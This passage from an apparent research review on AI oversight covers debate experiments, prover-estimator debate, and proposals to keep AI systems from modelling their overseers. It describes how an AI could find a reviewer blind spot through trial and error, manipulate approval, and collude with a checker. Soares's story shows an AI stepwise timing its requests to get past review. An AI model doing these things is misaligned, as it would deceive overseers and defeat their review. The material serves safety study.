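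Michael and colleagues introduced the consultancy comparison in 2023. They assigned each consultant an answer to defend, which was correct half the time. The experts could read a passage that the judges couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the AI experts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In debate, where each expert faced an opponent, making the AI systems more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

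These results partly reflect the fact that the passage was hidden from the judge, because two opponents together will quote more of it than one adviser would. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used problems on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Debate has also helped people whose existing beliefs might bias their judgment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and people abandoned a correct answer less often after debate. The mainstream group benefited more.

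More recent work has examined when a second AI helps. Earlier consultancy experiments often required an AI to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let an AI propose its own solution to a programming or logic problem and argue for it. This is closer to plan approval, where the AI defends a plan it chose. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker AI, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right.

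The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. On a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, the judges in those pairings improved by 14 to 16 points, mostly because they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. The gap in problem-solving ability between model and judge doesn't explain why the results varied. The stronger model solved about 9 percentage points more programming problems than its judge both in a pairing where the critic helped and in one where it didn't.

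Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings of critic and judge from the unsuccessful ones. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of accepting them on trust. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked the solution much less when they had a critic. A single critique also worked about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. The researchers warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule, and they chose problems whose answers a program can verify.

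*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
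|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debates clearly improved people's judgments, but the judges who decided alone were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. They also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. With about 100 people per experiment, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. The benefit reportedly carried over to related questions, but the improvement there was not statistically significant.

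AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. Overseers who hand the judging to a weaker AI therefore can't count on the benefit that people got. When judges of the same kind discussed a case as a group, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, but the reverse was true in mixed groups.

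Even good judges may find the task harder as the debaters improve. Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but its success rate, like those of the other games, declined as the overseen system became stronger. Yudkowsky also warns in his list that two sufficiently advanced AI systems might stop opposing each other. An AI that designs a dangerous machine could promise a share of the results to the AI that checks the design, even if they have different goals. Each system would have to be able to verify the other's commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks requires intelligence above human level.

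### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate has particular difficulty with long-range causal claims. The debaters can break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach something the judge can check, but a dishonest debater can divide even an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. Its opponent may know that the argument is wrong somewhere but be unable to find where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

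Suppose the AI supports its forecast for the clams with 100 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 37% chance. An opponent who examines any one step will find it convincing. The dishonest AI therefore wins if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, but an honest AI can't defend a complicated plan if the judge rejects every long argument.

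Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent a different job. It works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, without having to say which one is false.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim.

In the clam example, the estimator could assign 99% to every step and still doubt the conclusion. The prover then has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and can't win just because the estimator failed to find the flaw. In theory, the protocol guarantees that an honest estimator can beat any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover.

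An honest prover has a weaker guarantee, because it can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The argument about the clams is unstable. If each step were 99.9% likely instead of 99%, the whole argument would have a 90% chance of being right, and the debaters may be unable to tell which figure is correct. Overseers who used this protocol would reject some good plans because no stable argument for them existed. For an irreversible plan, that is a better mistake than approving a bad one. How many useful long-range plans have stable arguments remains an open question.

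*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth while using its explanations to pursue a hidden objective, for instance by disclosing information in the transcript that it shouldn't.

Judges also make predictable mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which a judge's systematic errors let dishonest debaters win. In an experiment they also cite, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Accuracy improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using several different kinds of judges, which are less likely to share the same errors. Another possibility is to keep the debaters from learning the judge's errors.

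## Why and how would an AI be kept from modelling its overseers?

Secrecy about a judge's errors might also protect overseers from the AI that writes the plan. An AI can't pick the explanation most likely to win approval if it can't predict how people will react. Several researchers have therefore proposed limits on what an AI learns or thinks about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for such limits in 2019, mainly because of what overseers can conclude from liking a design.

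### A design that looks good

In the transit example, people can judge a design only by procedures such as reading a report and saying yes or no. A *human model*, in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, is a model of those procedures. The worry is that an AI with a human model will favour the judges' approval wherever it conflicts with the city's needs. The AI could instead sacrifice approval for quality, but those designs wouldn't pass the trial runs, because people's judgement decides which designs pass.

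People also want not to be fooled, and an AI that modelled them well enough might respect that. But the overseers would then have to trust that the AI had learned this preference correctly, even though they were reviewing its designs because they weren't sure what it had learned.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence using *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two separate coin flips share none, while a coin flip and a photograph of the result share one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Giving an AI a model of humans raises the mutual information between its designs and the judgement people use to audit them.

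Suppose an AI designs transit systems for cities, half of which have too little money for a sound one. Any design for those cities must fall short in one of eight respects, such as night service, maintenance or fire safety. The reviewers approve every sound design and would notice a shortfall in seven of the respects, but they have a blind spot for the eighth. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, the shortfall lands in their blind spot one time in eight. If it seeks approval and knows about the blind spot, it can put the shortfall there every time.

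| What the AI knows about the blind spot | Mutual information | Flawed designs approved | Approved designs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 in 8 | 89% |
| It is one of four respects | 1 bit | 1 in 4 | 80% |
| It is one of two respects | 2 bits | 1 in 2 | 67% |
| Exactly which respect it is | 3 bits | All | 50% |

In the last row, the reviewers learn nothing from their own approval, because half of the designs were sound to begin with. The harm comes from what the AI knows about the reviewers' mistakes. Other mutual information can be harmless. An AI that knows only about trains will often produce good designs, and competent reviewers will approve them, so its designs and their judgement will tend to agree. In Kumar and Garrabrant's exam comparison, it does no harm for students to learn the subject from past papers, but they also learn what the examiners never ask.

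### From modelling to manipulating

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They imagine a space of all the AI systems that developers might build, in which more serious faults put a system further from the intended design. The first powerful AI will probably differ somewhat from its design, so the systems close to that design need to be safe too. They claim that in this space "human modelling is very close to human manipulation". A program that predicts which sentence will help an engineer understand a plan needs only a small change to predict which sentence will make her agree to it. A program that knows only about trains would have to learn psychology before it could do either.

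Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a reversed sign. Developers mean to build an AI with a limited task, but by mistake they build one that pushes some quantity as far as it can in the wrong direction. They would be better off if that quantity concerned abstract puzzles than if it concerned what people want, because in the second case the AI would use its information about human preferences to thwart them. Kumar and Garrabrant also list dangers that have less to do with explanations, such as the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person could itself suffer.

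Garrabrant has since put more weight on a different kind of closeness, which is how hard it is for overseers to tell two activities apart. With good tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings, they might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. It could be much harder to distinguish an honest use of a human model from a manipulative one. A ban on all modelling of people would give overseers a rule they have some hope of enforcing. I find this the most persuasive form of the argument, because it doesn't depend on how likely an AI is to start manipulating people.

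### Limiting what the AI thinks about

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that can model minds only with an approved set of simple models. Arbital compares it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his followers, who worked when scientists looked down on talk of what goes on inside people's heads. The restriction is meant to reduce several dangers, including manipulation of the programmers, conscious models of people, and runaway self-improvement.

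A behaviorist AI would keep its full understanding of material objects and technology. At the lake, it could work out how the chemical spreads and schedule the treatment using an approved rule such as "more people swim in warm weather". But it could not work out why one engineer distrusts chemicals, or which wording would persuade her.

Arbital outlines two ways to build one. In the more ambitious design, the AI notices when a problem is turning into one about minds and passes it to the approved models. It would have to notice this every time, even when the problem concerns something people only partly affect, such as boat traffic. The other design is an AI that doesn't improve itself and runs on algorithms its developers understand and have shaped to be bad at modelling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studies it, though they would struggle if it asked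 for a new one every second.

The programmers might be a special case. Arbital suggests letting the AI have a better model of some of their intentions, but not one good enough to manipulate them psychologically. An AI that has to explain its plans would probably need this exception, but the proposal doesn't specify how good the model can be before the AI could use it to manipulate them.

In a comment on the entry, Christiano doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that developers had more or less learned to control but that caused trouble once it started thinking about people. He would take such trouble as a sign of a deep fault that would probably do harm in some other way. Ignorance of people doesn't repair a faulty AI, and Arbital agrees that most other safety problems would still need solving. But Christiano's objection doesn't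 address the argument about audits. Overseers often won't know whether their AI has a deep fault, and they can learn more from reviewing its plans if it doesn't know how they review them.

Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in a work of fiction, where a cautious civilisation lists the principles it would follow if it had to build a limited AI in a hurry. One is that the AI shouldn't model other minds in accurate detail. Another is that it should think about separate subjects separately, so that it doesn't consult even its crude model of the operators while designing a machine. Because this second principle restricts when the AI uses its model of people, it would help to stop the AI from designing a plan around its overseers' blind spots. It would do less to stop persuasive explanations, since the AI presumably needs its model of the operators to explain things to them.

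*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a more general restriction, of which the behaviorist AI is one case. An AI with an *epistemic exclusion* doesn't model some chosen part of reality, or models it only crudely, and ideally doesn't want to know more. It can in principle still model everything else. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that predicts the rest of the world well but neither knows nor cares what is in your basement.

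It is hard to keep an AI ignorant of one fact because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how to build a good mathematician that never knows whether 333 is a prime number. It might have to ignore the rule that a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to a multiple of nine, and it would need some way to avoid the answer when asked to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. He also expects that many simple attempts to prevent modelling would lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job. At the lake, an AI barred from modelling its overseers could still record that proposals with "chemical" in the title tend to be rejected.

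Yudkowsky thinks a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice, since overseers don't need the AI to be totally ignorant of one subject and know everything about all the others. But *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that exclusions are likely to be only metastable, so a capable AI might eventually undo them.

### Limiting what the AI learns

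Developers could keep an AI from modelling its overseers by leaving information about people out of its training. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a proposal called *STEM AI*, in which developers train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't thinking about anything else. The AI could still work on protein folding, nanotechnology or cures for major diseases, and Hubinger thinks some of these could be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI would produce. It couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, because its safety depends on not thinking about them.

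Hubinger doesn't expect the restriction to be enough by itself. He thinks the most capable systems of this kind would probably have goals that put them at odds with people. A system that considers only scientific problems might also create another system that considers more. He suggests either preventing the AI from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve goals, or ensuring that any such process has no goal beyond its immediate task. Both might be easier if the AI never models people, because a system that models goal-directed creatures may be more likely to become goal-directed itself.

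Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a virtual world that a program generates. They think such an AI would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people, as today's language models are. It could still learn the skills the virtual world can teach, such as planning routes or solving puzzles, though even puzzles contain a little information about whoever designed them.

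The source of the AI's reward matters as well as the information developers show it. Methods such as debate normally rely on human judges, but Kumar and Garrabrant think some of the technical results might carry over to a version judged by an algorithm. For example, developers could use a traffic simulation to reward a transit AI, and people would see its designs only at the final review.

Christiano considered a similar idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, as a possible remedy for the human simulator. This is a reporter that tells people what they would believe instead of what is true. Developers could hide facts about people or details of the training process, hoping to make honest answers easier to learn than predictions of what people would say.

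Christiano found that this would block one route to the simulator but not another. An AI with no information about people would have no existing model of them to reuse in predicting their answers. But it could still infer how people see the world from the training questions and answers, and learn to translate its own picture of the world into theirs. He preferred to look for methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, although he was willing to reconsider if those failed.

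### Four strengths of restriction

These proposals differ in what they would keep an AI from modelling. The AI might have no model of any mind, no model of its particular overseers, no model of how they approve plans, or only coarse models of people.

| Restriction | What the AI might still know at the lake | Could it choose an explanation to win approval? |
|---|---|---|
| No model of any mind | How the chemical affects mussels and clams | No |
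| No model of these overseers | That most people dislike killing wildlife | Yes, using what persuades people in general |
| No model of the approval process | What worries the engineer, but not that her answer decides anything | No, but it might still try to please her |
| Only coarse models | That readers prefer short reports and object to dead animals | Yes, but crudely |

An AI with no model of any mind can compare explanations by length or by how well they match its forecasts, but not by how people will react to them. The STEM AI proposal aims to build such an AI. If it worked, the AI would not search for persuasive explanations at all.

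Hiding only the overseers' identities would prevent an AI from tailoring its explanation to one person, as some chatbots did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Overseers could also rotate, so that the AI never learned much about any one of them. But an AI that understood people in general could still use invented statistics, or any other trick that works on most people.

An AI that doesn't know about the approval process can't calculate how likely an explanation is to win approval, even if it knows a great deal of psychology. It could still understand what people want from a lake. But approval affects the future, so an AI that forecasts the state of the lake next year has a reason to find out what determines whether the treatment goes ahead. Developers could reduce that reason by having it make every forecast on the assumption that the plan will proceed. They would also have to avoid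 rewarding it for how satisfied or well informed the overseers are, because it could pursue either without knowing that anyone had to approve its plan.

Coarse models of the overseers prevent the least manipulation, because some of the most useful facts for manipulating people are simple. An AI that knows people object to dead animals can decide to leave the clams out of its report without understanding the engineer's personality. A coarse model makes subtler choices harder, such as which of two true sentences will reassure her, and the transit table suggests that anything the AI doesn't know about its overseers makes their approval somewhat better evidence.

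Kumar and Garrabrant are wary of this sort of compromise. They think developers should decide early in the design whether modelling people is a good idea, and then do it either very well or not at all. The behaviorist AI falls between these options because it relies on models that are good enough to be useful but too poor to be dangerous. It isn't obvious that such models exist for the task of giving explanations.

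None of the four restrictions stops training from rewarding persuasive habits, which an AI can learn without modelling anyone. Developers who want the full benefit of keeping an AI ignorant of its overseers would also have to stop training it on their own approval.

They would then still face the weaker bias that, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, comes from redesigning an AI after each rejection. In the transit example, suppose the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, the developers rebuild it after every rejection, and each new version puts the shortfall in a random place. By the fifth version, reviewers will have approved designs for about half of the underfunded cities, and 67% of all approved designs will be sound. That is no better than if the AI had narrowed the reviewers' blind spot to two possibilities. By the twentieth version, the share of approved designs that are sound falls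 to 52%.

Overseers could avoid this by refusing to look at a second version, because every sound design in this example passes the first time. But real systems also fail because of ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped number of trains, and nobody would abandon a transit system over one of those.

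## Can a capable AI be kept ignorant of its overseers?

In the transit example, the reviewers' blind spot does the least harm if the AI knows nothing about it. Developers can avoid telling the AI about the reviewers, but it may still learn about people from its task, its training text, or its overseers' responses to its plans.

### What a task reveals

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even specifying the transit task is hard without modelling people, since people will ride the trains. A designer needs to know when passengers travel and how far they will walk to a station.

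One commenter on their proposal thought the problem was nearly universal, because almost any practical way of describing the world has human assumptions built in, and quantum field theory might be the only exception. The commenter gave the example of measuring an AI's side effects. Any plan for the lake will move countless water molecules, so developers have to treat outcomes that differ only in the positions of those molecules as the same, but count an outcome with fewer live clams as different. This grouping depends on what people value, so an AI that uses it learns something about their values.

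Another commenter answered that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that a standard only fundamental physics can meet must be wrong. This seems right for plan approval, since an AI can know that dead clams count as damage without knowing whether a particular engineer reads the appendix. But the first commenter also warned that pushing hard to reduce human modelling might produce systems that still model people to some extent, but implicitly and in ways that are hard to understand. That would weaken Garrabrant's case for a complete ban, which relied on overseers being able to tell when an AI was thinking about people.

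A critic in the same discussion doubted that the restriction is feasible. If developers could control an AI's knowledge this precisely, they could also sidestep many other safety problems, which makes the proposal sound too good to be true. A defender agreed that sidestepping those problems was one of the proposal's main attractions, but admitted that nobody yet knows how to formalize restricting an AI to approved subjects.

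### What training text reveals

Many current AI systems start as language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people for other people to read. Keeping track of what a tenant wants and what she thinks her landlord already knows helps a model predict how her letter to him will continue. A language model can therefore learn a lot about people without anyone intending it to.

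*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 language models on this ability and on understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted understanding of speakers' meaning better than general language scores did. The paper calls its results suggestive evidence that the two abilities share internal mechanisms. If they do, removing an AI's theory of mind could also damage its ability to understand what its overseers are asking for.

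Language models may not have a coherent theory of people. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o's social reasoning lacked key signs of a causal model of other minds. This should not reassure overseers much, because a system can be persuasive without such a model. Its knowledge of people might even be harder to remove if it consists of separate habits, because developers would have no single thing to look for.

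### Removing a subject from a network

Researchers have tried to keep language models ignorant of other subjects, mostly hazardous technical ones. The simplest method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They searched each document for terms on a list, and if it contained at least two, they either discarded it or passed it to a small classifier for a closer look. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself.

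The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text meant to teach them the missing biology. That was more than ten times the resistance of models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

Language models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a test case. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the difference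 was only about 30 times. Both methods worked better on larger models, although the largest had just 1.8 billion parameters.

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, usually through further training that disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject. It doesn't require training a new model from scratch, but the knowledge often comes back quickly. A related approach is meant to protect a model before it learns the forbidden subject. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports one test in which models were trained on harmless economics material, then for ten rounds on forbidden material. The protected model ended with a score of 5.06% on the forbidden capability, slightly lower than the unprotected model's 6.50%.

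Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead let the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that they could remove:

1. They set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only this part changes.
3. When it trains on text known to be about other subjects, this part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
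4. Unlabelled text can change the whole network.
5. After training, they set the parameters in the reserved part to zero.

They tested this on a model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They then measured how much further training the model needed to become as good at biology as a model with nothing removed.

| How biology was kept out or removed | Steps needed to relearn it |
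|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Confining biology to removable parameters | 350 |

Confining a subject also helps when some of the text is unlabelled. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would have learned from about a million. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

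The main drawback was that the Wikipedia model needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept because their models had at most 254 million parameters.

### From biology to people

Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had sometimes made models less safe. They suspect the difference is that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

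Much of what an AI could use to manipulate its overseers is closer to the second kind. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, but evidence of what people want, fear and believe appears throughout novels, court reports, product reviews and instruction manuals. Filtering out all of that evidence would leave very little text, and training could still reward flattery and other persuasive habits.

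Facts about particular overseers are a better target for filtering. The overseers' names, their past decisions and the rules of the approval process probably appear in few documents, so developers could filter those documents out, much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology. This would suit the weaker restriction, which hides only information about the particular overseers.

But the AI can get the missing facts while it works. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness. An overseer who asks three questions about clams reveals what worries her, and the AI has to read the questions to answer them. The models became worse at using such passages after *circuit breaking*, a technique that disrupts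 a model's processing of a subject. But if overseers used it to disrupt the AI's processing of their questions, the AI might be unable to answer them.

Developers could also try to mislead the AI about its overseers. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar by adding false biology to the training data, but found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone. The false text often improved the filtered models' scores on tests of the removed knowledge, perhaps because it taught them how to guess the answers.

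One result is more encouraging for the behaviorist AI, which has to recognise questions about minds. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could still learn to refuse medical questions, and generalised this refusal better than models trained on unfiltered text. An AI may therefore be able to recognise a subject well enough to avoid it without knowing much about it. Questions about people may be harder to recognise, though, as the boat traffic example suggests.

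### Altering social reasoning directly

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that a model's theory of mind depends on. A typical test describes a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't look inside, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. In another version, someone tells Sam what the bag really contains.

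The researchers estimated which parameters most affected such answers. They left unchanged those that mattered most for language in general and replaced the others in this group with an average value. This changed as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change for four of the models.

| Model | Sam sees only the label | Someone tells Sam the truth | Average of eight tasks |
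|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 → 32 | 94.5 → 81.5 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.5 → 96 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 61 → 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 25 | 92.5 → 65 | 67 → 43 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 62 → 63 |

Most models' average scores fell sharply, while random changes had no such effect. But the models also got worse when Sam knew the truth, and one got better at the question about her false belief, so the alterations don't seem to have removed a specific ability to reason about mistaken beliefs. The altered models were also worse at copying text, especially long passages, and most scored lower on a general knowledge exam.

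Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way most of these models track word order. Jamba tracks it differently, and the researchers found no parameters in it that had the same effect. The changes seem to have impaired the models' ability to follow a story, which they would need to answer any question about Sam. The reported drops may also overstate the typical effect, because for each model the researchers chose the number of changes that hurt its theory-of-mind scores most. The study therefore doesn't show that developers can remove social reasoning without damaging much else.

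### Ignorance as a reason to learn

Even if developers could remove an AI's knowledge of its overseers, the AI might have a reason to regain it. If its success depends on their approval, any fact that helps it predict their decisions is useful to it, and more so the less it already knows.

In the transit example, the AI might need to know only that the reviewers approve some flawed designs and reject others. Suppose it has many underfunded cities to plan for. It can put the shortfall in a different one of the eight respects each time and record the verdicts. It will find the blind spot after at most seven verdicts, and after between four and five on average. From then on, it can get every flawed design approved. Its only model of the reviewers is a list of eight items with one marked, which a ban on modelling minds might not cover.

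Crude rules, such as avoiding the word "chemical" in titles, can also work surprisingly well. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always picking the longest answer on a standard four-choice test of hazardous biology would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Developers could erase the AI's memory of earlier verdicts, but the verdicts would still affect its behaviour if it was trained on them. Developers could also fix its predictions about people in advance, so that it never expects to benefit from improving those predictions. The AI would then have no reason to learn about people, unless it built the kind of substitute model that Yudkowsky expects.

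Rebuilding a general understanding of people would be much harder than finding one blind spot. The Wikipedia model needed about 92 million tokens of text to relearn biology. An engineer who wrote a thousand words a day to the AI for ten years would produce only about 5 million tokens, although a more capable AI would probably learn faster. General problem-solving ability also doesn't seem to bring social skill automatically. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without that training. The test format may partly explain this, since some reasoning models did far better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

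### Deep deceptiveness

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a capable AI could also recreate a forbidden behaviour from harmless parts. He calls this problem "deep deceptiveness" and illustrates it with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology lab. Its developers' training against deception has taught it to cut off any thought that leads toward deception, including thoughts about operators reviewing its work.

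When the AI sends long instructions, the operators take time to read them and sometimes reject them. The developers have kept the rejections out of its memory, so it sees only that longer instructions bring longer delays. The story then goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates from the delays and estimates that its next set of instructions has a more than 1% chance of locking up the lab for 200 years.
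2. It looks for patterns and finds that delays depend on how long and how unusual the instructions are, and on what kinds of questions the operators have asked that day.
3. It begins to ask why, but its training cuts the thought off.
4. A part of the AI that deals with stalled work translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections. Some points stand for operators, and the strengths of some connections stand for how carefully they check.
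5. A search through the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first.

The AI has now found a way around its operators' review without having a thought that would have been flagged as deceptive in training. Each step is also useful in ordinary work. Developers couldn't train an AI never to look at a difficult problem from a new angle without making it much less capable. Soares thinks the underlying problem is that evading review really would help the AI achieve its goal, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts.

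Ignorance makes things worse in this story. If the AI had remembered the rejections, it would have had evidence that they don't put the lab out of action for centuries.

Soares admits that the details are implausible, and his story can't show how likely such a failure is. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would use an abstract network instead of something more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair but expects any AI able to do the work to have some weakness of this general kind. He doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception wouldn't serve, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless steps combine into a harmful one.

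His argument applies most directly to an AI that knows about people but has learned not to think about them. An AI that never learned about people would have less information to use. Still, in much of the story, the AI needs only a record of what it sent and how long each reply took, which few developers would think to hide.

### Tasks with little contact with people

An AI has a reason to learn about people only if they affect what it is trying to achieve. If it plays a simple video game and judges its moves entirely by a simulation of that game, it gains nothing by studying the person who can switch it off. Some proposals for scientific AI rely on the same idea. For example, an AI could search for a new superconductor using only a model of how electrons behave in crystals, and its score would not depend on what anyone thought of the result.

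A narrow system can be safe in this respect even if it contains some information about people. One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant imagined a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The training data describes a great deal of human behaviour, but nobody would worry that the model might plan the perfect crime, because it only produces a probability for each case and cannot search for actions that would change that probability.

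A simulation of how the chemical spreads through the lake could work indefinitely without any information about the overseers. If developers extended it to choose the treatment dates, it would have to predict when people swim and take out their boats. If they also scored it on how many of its plans the overseers approved, learning about the overseers could raise its score.

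## What do overseers lose when the AI does not model them?

An AI that knows little about its overseers can give them worse explanations, because what helps one reader may confuse another. Its plans can also be worse, because it knows less about what the overseers want. A simulation of a chemical spreading through a lake doesn't have this problem, since it works equally well whoever reads the results. Overseers can make up for some of the loss in explanations and plans by doing more of the work themselves.

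### Doing what people mean

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how much they use a model of what people want or believe. At the lake, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the AI knows about people | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Only the order | Propose ways to kill mussels, including ones that kill swimmers |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Which things people generally care about | Protect the swimmers without being told |
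| Do What You Know I Understood | What the overseers expect to happen | Point out that they expect the clams to survive |
| Do What I Know I Mean | How people behave and why | Guess that they want to unclog the town's water pipe |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | What might change their minds | Warn them that silt is clogging the pipe, not mussels |
| Extrapolated volition | What they would want if they were as smart as the AI | Act on that instead of the order |

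An AI with no model of people starts at the top of the table, where overseers have to check every effect of every plan and veto the ones they dislike. The most obvious loss is the ability to give *vague orders*. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) concede in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a written objective usually leaves out things people care about. Developers would like the machine to fill the gaps, but it is hard to see how it could without modelling people. If it can't, overseers would have to write "clear the mussels" as a long list of requirements.

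The AI also can't tell which side effects to report. The treatment will change thousands of quantities, and without knowing what matters to people, the AI can only rank them by something like physical size. It would rank half a degree of warming across the whole lake near the top, and the death of the last 300 clams of a rare species near the bottom. Overseers can give the AI a list of things they care about, which gets it to the second level without having to model anyone's mind, but the list will leave out anything they forgot to include.

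Choosing which questions to ask is a similar problem. The AI can work out which answers would change its plan most, since that is a fact about the plan, but not which answers are obvious. It might ask whether the swimmers should survive just before asking something the overseers need to think about, such as whether to protect the clams or the town's water supply. If it has 200 questions and each takes five minutes, the overseers will spend about 17 hours answering them.

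An AI that doesn't model its overseers can't fit an explanation to them, because that requires some estimate of what they already know, as model reconciliation does. It must either explain everything or write for an imaginary standard reader. It also can't detect a misunderstanding. Suppose it reports that treatment lasts six weeks, and the overseers assume that the lake will reopen then, when it will actually stay closed until autumn. An AI that tracked their beliefs could correct them. Without tracking them, it could still compare its forecast with one the overseers had written down, but this would catch only mistakes about the questions that forecast covered.

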